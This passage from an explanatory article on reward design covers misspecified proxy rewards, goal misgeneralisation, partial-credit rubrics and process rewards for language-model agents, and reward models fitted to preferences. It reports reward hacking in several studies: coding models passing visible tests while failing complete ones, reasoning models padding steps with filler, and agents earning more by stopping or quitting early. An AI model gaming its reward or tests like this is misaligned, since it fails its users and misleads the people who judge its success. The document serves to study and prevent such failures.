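The designer can now train the agent for longer, or train a larger network, and watch reward and completion together. If both rise, the learner was the problem. If reward rises while completion falls, the reward is probably the problem. If neither changes, the agent may be stuck or may already have the best policy under the reward, and the designer can tell which only from the comparison in step 2.

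Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the best-known experiments of this kind. They used four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of fault:

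- *Misweighting* means using the right terms with the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for harsh acceleration.
- An *ontological* fault replaces one measure of a concept with another, such as average speed in place of commuting time. Rewarding metres in place of finishing would fall under this heading.
- A *scope* fault measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed on the highway but not on local streets.

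Pan and colleagues varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped suddenly when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one of the sudden cases, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars instead of their commuting time. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose the twenty cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if the other car stays on the ramp, and all 21 travel at 22 if it merges. Stopping gives a higher reward, because the average is still 23.8 with the stationary car included. The reward doesn't count the time of the stopped car's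 passengers, who never arrive.

Training time had a similar effect in Riverraid. With a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the researchers' overview of their nine proxies lists no drop for either of the Riverraid ones. More precise actions and better observations also tended to lower the true reward in the tasks where they tried them. But extra capability didn't always do harm. When the plane was rewarded for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on.)

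Checking beforehand that a proxy usually agrees with the true objective would not have caught most of these failures, because in most of the tasks the two rewards were still positively correlated across the trained agents' own episodes. Pan and colleagues also found no reliable way to detect the failures. They compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they built did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five test sets.

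Later experiments support the finding that these proxies can do serious harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, with five runs of each. In traffic, the starting policy, modelled on human drivers, had a true reward of −2,280. Agents trained on average speed fell to −57,380, while agents trained on the true reward reached −930. Training on the proxy also pushed true reward far below the starting policy's in the other two tasks. For the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed Pan and colleagues' setup, using the patient's costs as the proxy and health as the true objective. They didn't vary model size, so their results don't test the claim that larger networks do worse.

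That claim has held up less well for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training on a reward model than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights under a weak automatic grader. For all three, the rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

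Some recent results even point the other way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, with a reward that favoured refusals. A judge model classed 42.6% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as reward hacking, but 18.3% of those from a 32-billion-parameter one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, showed coding agents one set of tests and hid another that tested the same features in combination. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

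One likely reason for the difference is that Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while a large language model can often do the task properly before reinforcement learning begins. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to generalize about scale from the hacking rates of different models, which seems right. Improvement with size doesn't prove that the reward is sound, either. Yao and colleagues' largest model still gave worse answers after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9% of comparisons.

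Training for longer is the more useful test, partly because nothing else changes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded a coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its score on those tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete set peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The final model was one of the worst at the complete set, so it helps to save versions during training and check completion for each.

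Pan and colleagues warned that sudden shifts come with little notice, but Beigi and colleagues could predict sustained hacking about 40 steps before it began by questioning the model about a fixed set of flawed solutions. They knew which flaws their tests contained, however, so their result is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has noticed. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to use earlier reference runs to predict the onset of hacking before training, and reports that the predictions carry over to other model sizes and learning rates.

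### Step 4: Change the setting

If an agent finishes on its training courses but stops short on new ones, it may have learned a goal that matched the reward only during training, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

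The CoinRun reward isn't misspecified. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, but this agent scores badly on its training reward whenever it misses the coin. The comparison in step 2 would therefore show no fault in the reward. Lack of skill isn't the problem either, since the agent gets through the level without trouble. More training on the same levels wouldn't help, because running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward there.

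Evaluators can find out which goal an agent has learned by changing one feature of the setting at a time. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

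Another of their experiments shows that an agent can learn to pursue partial progress even when only the end result earns reward. The agent had to pick up keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. A progress reward isn't the only source of this behaviour, so removing one won't necessarily stop it.

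A completion rate in a changed setting needs a baseline, because an agent may finish by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a script that just moved right and jumped at random, which got it in 55.50%. The researchers also saw their agent jump against the end wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

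The usual remedy is to vary whatever was constant in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes another approach, training the agent to minimize its worst-case *regret*, the gap between its return and the best possible return in a setting.

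A designer could test the agent that stops at 90 metres by lengthening the course to 120 metres. If the agent still stops at 90, it has probably learned to stop at that point on the course. If it stops at 110, something near the finish is making it stop.

### Step 5: Check the progress statistic

The progress figure itself may be wrong. Bora's humanoid was supposed to copy a reference movement of standing on one leg and lifting the other. Training followed a *curriculum*, meaning the task got harder as the robot improved. Whenever the average error over ten joints and the whole movement was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), the software raised the required lift height.

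The average error stayed at 0.06–0.07 radians, far below the limit, so the software raised the target seven times and never blocked an increase. But the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its position by about 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees. The robot was keeping both feet on the ground, which kept it from falling, so a rule against falling didn't catch the problem.

The average hid the failure because one joint was wrong for only part of the time. If one of J joints misses by e during a fraction ρ of the movement, and every other error is at most ε, then

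average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

With ten joints and ρ at about 0.3, the hip's miss added only 0.3 × 1.03/10, or about 0.03 radians. Even with ε at 0.04, the robot would have passed the test with any hip miss below 10 × (0.25 − 0.04)/0.3 = 7 radians, which is more than a full turn, so no hip failure could have made it fail.

Bora replaced the average with the largest error among the joints the movement uses, and added a direct test of the outcome, which requires the lifted foot to carry less than one newton for long enough and to rise high enough. Bora also recommends counting refusals, because a test that everything passes gives no information about skill. The limit must also be achievable. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, when the reference movement reached only about 30% at half height.

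The root problem in this case was the reference pose, not the reward or the learner. The pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot, so the robot couldn't have held it without falling. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none of them got the robot onto one leg. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees made the movement feasible. When Bora played the corrected movement directly through the joints, the raised foot stayed off the ground throughout. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and a single training run, but the arithmetic of the average applies to any progress score that combines many parts.

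### Reading one set of logs

In this invented case, an agent earns one point per metre on a 100-metre course and 20 more for finishing, but loses 40 if it falls into a ditch at the 90-metre mark. Stopping ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted. The designer saves the agent at three points in training, also trains a larger network, and tests each of the four 1,000 times without exploration noise.

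| Agent | Finished | Fell at 90 m | Stopped at 90 m | Stopped at 40 m | Average metres | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 73 | 67 |
| 10 million steps | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 87 | 83 |
| 50 million steps | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0% | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| 50 million steps, larger network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90 | 90 |

Completions fall from 30% to 2% during training, and to zero with the larger network, even though the average distance looks like steady progress. Since reward rises throughout, the reward is the most likely cause of the decline.

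Stopping at 90 metres scores more on average than trying to cross the ditch. A stop scores 90 points. A finish scores 120 and a fall scores 50, and the agents that tried to cross fell half the time, so trying averages 85. Comparing one finished episode with one stopped episode is misleading because it leaves out the falls. Trying is better only for an agent that clears the ditch more than 57% of the time.

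The designer therefore needs to know whether a better-trained agent could do that. In practice runs, the agent starts at the 80-metre mark, can't choose to stop, and is rewarded only for finishing. These runs bring its success rate to 55%, and further practice doesn't improve it. At 55%, trying averages 88.5 points, so stopping still earns more. If practice had raised the rate to 90%, trying would have averaged 113 points, so the reward would have been sound and the right remedy would have been more practice at the ditch.

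The designer also fills in the ditch for a few test runs, and the agent runs to the finish. It has learned to avoid the ditch rather than to head for the 90-metre mark. The completion check matches video of the runs, so the log is reliable too.

The reward is at fault if the designer would rather have 55% finishes and 45% falls than no finishes. Stopping may be the right policy if a fall would wreck an expensive robot, but if a fall only means resetting a simulation, the completion bonus is too small. By the formula from the section on completion bonuses, the bonus must exceed 22.7 points for an agent that clears the ditch 55% of the time, and 30 for one that clears it half the time. A bonus of 50 would make trying worthwhile for any agent with a success rate above 40%, including the one saved after 2 million steps.

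## Partial credit for language-model agents

Distance can't measure the progress of a language model that repairs a program or plans an event, so its designer has to count something else. If automatic tests check the result, the designer can reward the share of tests that pass. For tasks without such tests, a *rubric* lists the conditions that together define completion, such as "the calendar shows the new location" and "every volunteer has an invitation", and the agent's reward is the share of those conditions it meets. In long tasks, a judge (usually another language model) can count the sub-goals the agent has reached. The designer can also score each step of the agent's reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right.

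These partial-credit rewards don't measure progress quite the way distance does. A runner has to pass the 40-metre mark to reach the 90-metre mark, but a program can pass most of its tests with a method that will never pass the rest. Early stages can also earn too much credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 for passing tests. A program that just prints "hello" therefore earns 0.6. If a serious attempt either passes every test or crashes and earns 0.2, its average reward is higher than 0.6 only if it passes more than half the time.

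### The average and the product

Let b_j be 1 if an attempt meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With M criteria,

average = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_M)/M

completion = b₁ × b₂ × … × b_M

An agent can have a high average score across a task's criteria while almost never meeting all of them. Suppose a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 0.9, but it completes only 35% of its tasks. To complete 90%, it would have to meet each criterion about 99% of the time.

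An average also has the same weakness as a sum of driving terms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. Giving the critical criterion more weight helps, but enough easy criteria can still outweigh it. The product prevents this, but it gives the agent nothing to learn from until some attempt meets every criterion.

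Some designs limit partial credit without eliminating it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the weighted average to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Optional criteria then count only if the response passes this test. Another option, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls conjunctive grouping, is to bundle criteria and give credit for a bundle only if all its criteria are met. With six criteria in two bundles of three, an attempt that meets five criteria scores 1/2 instead of 5/6.

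Strict gates, like multiplying scores together, can leave partial progress unrewarded. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, found that an earlier benchmark's rule of giving zero whenever a critical check fails often gave no credit for real progress. In one task, an agent added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. *PPT-Eval* therefore uses a softer formula that gives some credit for the circle. This seems reasonable for measuring how far an agent got, but as a training reward it has the usual drawback that the agent can keep the credit without ever fixing the diagram.

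### Rewarding the criteria that most attempts miss

In *CompoWorld*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on tasks that span several online services. In one task, the agent prepares a community meetup. It has to find the instructions in a mailbox, check the weather forecast and, if the forecast includes snow, move the event online and invite the volunteers to the online meeting. After learning from demonstrations, the agent already had high rubric scores because it met most of the easy criteria, but it still had trouble meeting all the criteria at once.

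*CompoWorld* keeps the average but changes the weights. For each task, the agent makes a group of attempts. If p_j is the share of those attempts that meet criterion j, the weight of that criterion is

w_j = λ + (1 − p_j)

and attempt i earns

R_i = (w₁b_i1 + … + w_M b_iM)/(w₁ + … + w_M)

where b_ij is 1 if attempt i meets criterion j. The constant λ is a small positive number that keeps every weight above zero. The rarer a success is within the group, the more it earns, and only a complete attempt earns 1.

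For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task with three criteria. Three attempts meet criteria 1 and 2, and one meets criteria 1 and 3. With λ = 0.1, the weights for criteria 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.85.

| Attempts | Criteria met | Plain average | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| One | 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

All four attempts get the same reward under the plain average, so the agent learns nothing from them. Reweighting gives a higher reward to the attempt that differs from the other three.

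That attempt is no closer to completion than the others, though. Training on this group makes the agent meet criterion 3 more often and criterion 2 less often, until about half the attempts meet each and the weights are equal again. This may help because an agent that regularly meets each criterion in separate attempts is more likely to meet both together by chance than one that has stopped meeting criterion 3 altogether and would have to rediscover it first. An attempt that meets all three criteria earns the full reward.

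Reweighting has no effect when the attempts differ on only one criterion. Suppose all four meet criteria 1 and 2, and one of them also meets criterion 3. The plain average gives the three incomplete attempts 0.67 and the complete one 1. Reweighting lowers the 0.67 to 0.19, which looks like a much stronger signal. But the training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Either way, the complete attempt ends up with +1.73 and the others with −0.58. In general, if only criterion k varies and W is the sum of the weights, then

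R_i − mean = (w_k/W)(b_ik − p_k)

standard deviation = (w_k/W)√(p_k(1 − p_k))

and w_k/W cancels when the first is divided by the second. (A criterion that every attempt fails has the largest weight of all, but it can't separate the attempts either.) So the method matters mostly in the middle of training, when attempts fail in different ways. If the agent already does everything right except for one stubborn criterion, a plain average would teach it just as much.

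*CompoWorld* compares training runs with and without reweighting, using λ = 0.01 and groups of eight. On an evaluation set, the reweighted run started lower, at about 0.63 against 0.68, and moved ahead around step 50. By step 140 it had reached about 0.76, while the other run had slipped to 0.67. *CompoWorld* calls these numbers "scores" without specifying whether they measure partial credit or full completion, even though the method is about that distinction.

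The overall results are good, but little of the improvement came from the reward. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the finished agent completed 32.33% of the tasks, compared with 10.33% for the model it started from. Its average partial score rose from 41.94 to 72.68. If the test's six business areas count equally, failed attempts still earned about 60% of the available credit. Across eight benchmarks, the agent gained an average of 9.17 points, of which only 1.2 came from reinforcement learning and the rest from 3,000 demonstrations. On AutomationBench, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations without reinforcement learning completed 32.67% of the tasks, so the completion-focused reward doesn't seem to have increased completions on that test.

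### When economy pays for quitting

Rewards for sub-goals often include something for efficiency as well. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an agent that carries out spoken-style requests by tapping and swiping on real phones. A judge model decides how many sub-goals the task requires (N_nec) and how many of them the agent reached (N_done). If the agent took T steps, it earns

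R = ½ × N_done/N_nec + ½ × N_nec/T

The first half rewards progress. The second half is meant to discourage detours, but it doesn't depend on reaching any sub-goal. Suppose a task has four sub-goals, where the first two take four steps and the last two take eight more.

| The agent stops | Steps | Progress half | Economy half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After two sub-goals | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
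| After all four | 12 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The formula as printed has no upper limit, so an agent that declares the task finished on its first step earns three times as much reward as one that completes the task. The software may well have a limit that the report leaves out. Capping the economy half at 0.5 would reduce the reward for quitting on the first step to 0.5, but an agent that stops after two sub-goals would still score higher than one that finishes the task.

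The agent also gets a rating for each action: +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was useless but harmless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. A sensible judge would give −1 for stopping too early. But training compares each rating with the others in the same attempt, so the rating has no effect when an attempt has only one step.

There is no sign that the phone agent exploited any of this. Reinforcement learning on live phones raised its success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on a test that gives no partial credit. One likely reason is that the agent had already learned from verified demonstrations and seldom tried quitting at once, so it had little chance to learn to prefer quitting. A penalty for drifting away from that starting point would have helped too. A less experienced agent trained with the same formula might still learn to quit early. The maze reward of Ramasubramanian and colleagues,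 from the section on completion bonuses, has the same two halves but rewards a short path only if it reaches the goal. If the phone agent's reward had that condition, stopping after two sub-goals would earn 0.25 and finishing would still earn 0.67.

The judge's rules also affected the results. In an early version, an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions. The vivo team instead required it to pass every check on a list of small checks, each tied to a particular screen, and ran the judge five times per attempt instead of once. The success rate after training rose from 72.52% to 77.42%. Because the team made both changes together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from requiring every check and how much from averaging out the judge's mistakes.

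### Fractions of tests in programming

Programming allows the cleanest comparison between partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards, because the same tests can supply both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with each reward, keeping everything else the same. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of new problems the trained models solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

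| Model and method | One attempt: all tests | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all tests | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these set-ups, rewarding the share of tests passed clearly sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. By the end of training, partial credit made little difference to single-attempt results, except with Qwen3-4B, where it made them worse. With 16 attempts, partial credit gave slightly worse results in every case. Giving more weight to difficult tests didn't help either.

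The reward was informative enough, since nearly half the attempts in groups with differing scores fell between zero and one, but it sometimes favoured the wrong programs. Li and colleagues collected 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and had a judge model sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those whose approach was wrong or far too slow. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of those, the best program with a flawed approach passed more tests than the best repairable one.

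One of the problems is to compute, for every position in a grid of numbers, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program multiplied everything together and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers grew too large. Another program had a sound approach but a logical error, and passed fewer tests. Training on the share of tests passed makes the first program more likely and the second less likely, which is the wrong direction if the goal is to pass every test.

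Partial credit did help in a different experiment, after some fixes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary* that easy tests usually outnumber hard ones. In one collection, more than half of the problems had test sets made up of over 90% easy tests, meaning tests that the untrained model passed more than 80% of the time. If a problem has 19 easy tests and one hard one, passing the hard test adds only 0.05 to the reward.

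Their reward gives a test less weight the more often the current model passes it, much as *CompoWorld* does with criteria. It also divides each weight by an estimate of how many other tests are about equally difficult, so that 19 easy tests don't count 19 times over. A separate reward for passing everything comes on top. These are the success rates on competition problems from Codeforces, where the model had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results in between:

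| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 31.61% |
| Share of tests | 29.41% |
| Reweighted tests | 37.62% |
| Reweighted tests plus a reward for passing all | 40.44% |

The plain share again did worse than all-or-nothing, both on this benchmark and on two of the other four. The full method gained 8.83 points. Without the partial-credit term it still reached 34.68%, so that term accounts for about 5.8 of those points. When the model had only one try per problem, the gains were much smaller, averaging 1.26 points over all the benchmarks.

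Using the plain share of tests passed as the reward has clearly worked once, in the warm-up in *RL Grokking Recipe* described in the first section. Li and colleagues tried the same sequence, with partial credit for the first third of training and all-or-nothing rewards after that. Their model solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, practically the same as without the warm-up.

The starting points probably explain most of the difference. By the end of training, Li and colleagues' model could solve about three quarters of its training problems under either reward, so it had plenty of full successes to learn from. The model in *RL Grokking Recipe* had none. But partial credit doesn't always help when full successes are missing. In groups without a single full pass, Li and colleagues found that an update based on the share of tests passed hardly changed the probability of a known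 correct solution. Partial credit also requires that passing more tests bring a program closer to a correct one, and the grid problem shows how easily that fails. A quick way to check is to read a few dozen failed programs and see whether the higher-scoring ones are easier to repair.

### Scoring each step of reasoning

A half-finished proof can't be checked by running tests, so some designers use a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a written solution. If the reward is simply the sum of these scores, and most steps get a positive score, longer solutions tend to get a higher reward.

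*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in small models trained on mathematics. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six well-rated steps could earn more than the answer. The model learned to write long strings of tiny steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and later produced steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. One solution collected 146 points. Like the bicycle rider that went in circles, the model could keep earning rewards for progress without completing the task, but it didn't have to return to its starting point to earn more.

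They tried two repairs. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and then replaces anything positive with zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something:

r = min(score − η, 0)

*Differencing* rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no reward and the one before it gets its full score, because the reward for the answer already covers the end of the solution. The differences telescope, as progress rewards do, so they add up to the score of the first step. From any later step onwards, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score, so padding after a step can't increase this total.

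Another possible fix is to use only the worst step's score as the reward. The table shows how all four rules treat a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, before and after the model adds ten filler steps that each score 0.95.

| Rule | Four steps | With ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 12.1 |
| Clipping at 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Differencing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |

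Gao and colleagues tested the first three rules on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 24.90% of a standard set of competition problems before training and 30.58% after training on correct answers alone. Adding the plain sum of step scores to the reward lowered this to 11.16% after the first of five passes through the data, and it got worse after that. With clipping the model reached 30.30%, with differencing 30.68%, and with both 31.44%. Clipping and differencing clearly prevented the drop, but the best version beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than a point, so it is unclear whether the process reward model was worth using.

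*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a solution should earn the lowest of its step scores, because a chain of reasoning is no better than its worst step. This minimum is similar to the product of criteria in that one bad part makes the reward low, but it still separates a slightly wrong solution from a hopeless one. In practice, the paper uses a smooth version that weights each score r in proportion to e^(−r/0.1), so the lowest scores get nearly all the weight.

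Training was much less stable with the sum than with the minimum. With the sum, it collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3% without seeing any correct answers during training, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers only. It also reached a given accuracy in about a third of the steps. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the minimum with correct answers for a tenth of the problems.

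That last figure needs some care. Nearly all of the improvement comes from one of the five tests, on which the score jumped from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the combined reward averages 46.0% and correct answers alone 45.3%. The combination also did best with two other starting models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points over correct answers alone, so there is probably a real benefit, but it is smaller than the headline number suggests. (All of these scores are for the best version saved during training, which flatters any method that later collapses.)

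Training on step scores alone eventually collapsed, even with the minimum. Around training step 270, the model started to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model rates each step from the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed. The minimum can't prevent this because a response with no real steps has no bad steps to penalize. Adding a reward for correct answers can prevent it, and Cheng and colleagues saw stable training when they had answers for a tenth of the problems. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with a different model, the model collapsed within five training steps of producing its first long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct.

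Other attempts have gone less well. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways to divide solutions into steps and score them, with three model sizes and two problem sets, and finding none that worked. A score that made sense for linear algebra was of little use for logic. Negative results like this are easy to leave out of a paper, so they may be more common than the literature suggests.

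Designers can also use step scores early in training and then withdraw them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers, with one judge model scoring every turn and another helping to score the result. When the weight on the turn scores was constant, those scores kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks, because it had started to reason for too long and make redundant tool calls. On three of the four types of task, it did worse than an agent trained on results alone. In another run, they reduced the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates, and the overall score rose to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for results alone.

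Most of that gain came from the longest tasks, in which the agent adds sound and transitions and typically needs more than 60 turns. On these tasks it scored 0.201 when trained on results alone, 0.239 with constant turn scores and 0.293 with turn scores that faded out. The evaluation set has only 26 such tasks, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the pattern in programming, where partial credit helped most while success was rare. The agent had learned from the turn scores to look at the footage before editing it, and it no longer needed them once it could learn from the results.

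## What preference data teach a reward model about progress

Rewards based on distance, tests or rubrics require someone to write down what counts as progress. When nobody can, a designer can ask people to compare attempts, then fit a reward to their choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for complex tasks, and most later work uses the same formula.

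### Fitting a reward to choices

People watch pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and say which clip they prefer. The reward model gives every step in a clip a number, r̂. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the method assumes that a person picks clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Equal sums give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on r̂, and the agent's new attempts supply new clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the tasks' own rewards. People took three to five seconds over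 each comparison.

The formula assumes that a choice depends only on what happens inside the two clips. It is easiest to see what the reward model learns by starting with a *labeller* (the person or program that chooses) for whom this is exactly true.

### A labeller who counts metres

Suppose a program chooses between two clips of k steps each, and picks clip 1 with probability σ(D₁ − D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are the metres the agent covers in each clip. With enough comparisons, the best-fitting reward model reproduces these probabilities exactly, so the rewards it gives the two clips satisfy R₁ − R₂ = D₁ − D₂ for every pair. R − D is therefore the same number, K, for every clip.

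If the agent can stand still, that settles the reward for each step. A clip in which the agent stands still throughout covers no distance, so its k identical steps add up to K, and each has a reward of K/k. Now take a clip in which the agent moves d metres and then stands still for the other k − 1 steps. The whole clip adds up to d + K, and the standing steps account for (k − 1)K/k of that. The reward for the move is therefore

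r̂ = d + K/k

which is distance per step plus a constant.

The reward model has learned the labeller's measure of progress, including its faults. If the labeller counts distance covered in any direction, the agent can earn reward by going in circles. If the labeller counts metres towards the finish, stopping at 90 metres still earns nine tenths of the reward for finishing (ignoring the constant), and the left path at the fork still scores higher than the right one. Collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model match the labeller's measure more closely.

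The size of the fitted reward r̂ also depends on how consistent the labeller is. A labeller who picks with probability σ(3(D₁ − D₂)) makes fewer mistakes, and the fitted reward is three times as large. This larger scale alone doesn't change which policy is best. But if the designer then adds a completion bonus by hand, the bonus needed at the fork rises from 48 points to about 145.

Simulated labellers are popular in research because they cost nothing and the researchers know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues used one that picked whichever clip had more of the task's own reward. In the robot tasks, that reward was a formula of distances, positions and velocities. Agents trained on 1,400 of these choices did slightly better than agents trained on the formula itself. This is good evidence that the method recovers the labeller's reward, but it can't show whether that reward was good.

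The choices of a labeller who never makes a mistake can also leave out something that matters for finishing the task. At the ditch from the first section, such a labeller always prefers a successful jump to stopping, and stopping to a fall, whether a fall loses 5 points or 500. The reward model can't learn from these choices alone whether the jump is worth the risk. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this with a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose. A loss takes away 10 points, and the labeller makes the same choices whether a win adds 9 points, which makes the gamble a bad one, or 11, which makes it a good one. Mistakes help if the labeller makes more of them when two clips are close in value, because their frequency then shows how far apart the values are.

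### The constant that equal clips leave open

Adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds kc to the total reward of each clip when both clips have k steps. The difference between the totals doesn't change, so no number of equal-length comparisons can determine c. If all episodes have the same length, c doesn't matter. But if an agent can end an episode early or prolong it, c rewards the agent for each extra step if it is positive and penalizes the agent if it is negative.

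The table shows the return from r̂ = d + c on the 100-metre course. The agent runs one metre per step, and an episode lasts at most 400 steps, ending early if the agent falls.

| c | Finish in 100 steps | Stand at 90 m until time runs out | Fall at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 130 | 11 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 50 | −110 | 5 |
| −1.2 | −20 | −390 | −2 |

All four rewards fit the labeller's choices equally well. If c is above 1/30, the agent scores higher by lingering at 90 metres than by finishing. If c is below −1, every step forward loses points, so the agent scores highest by ending the episode as soon as it can, even by falling.

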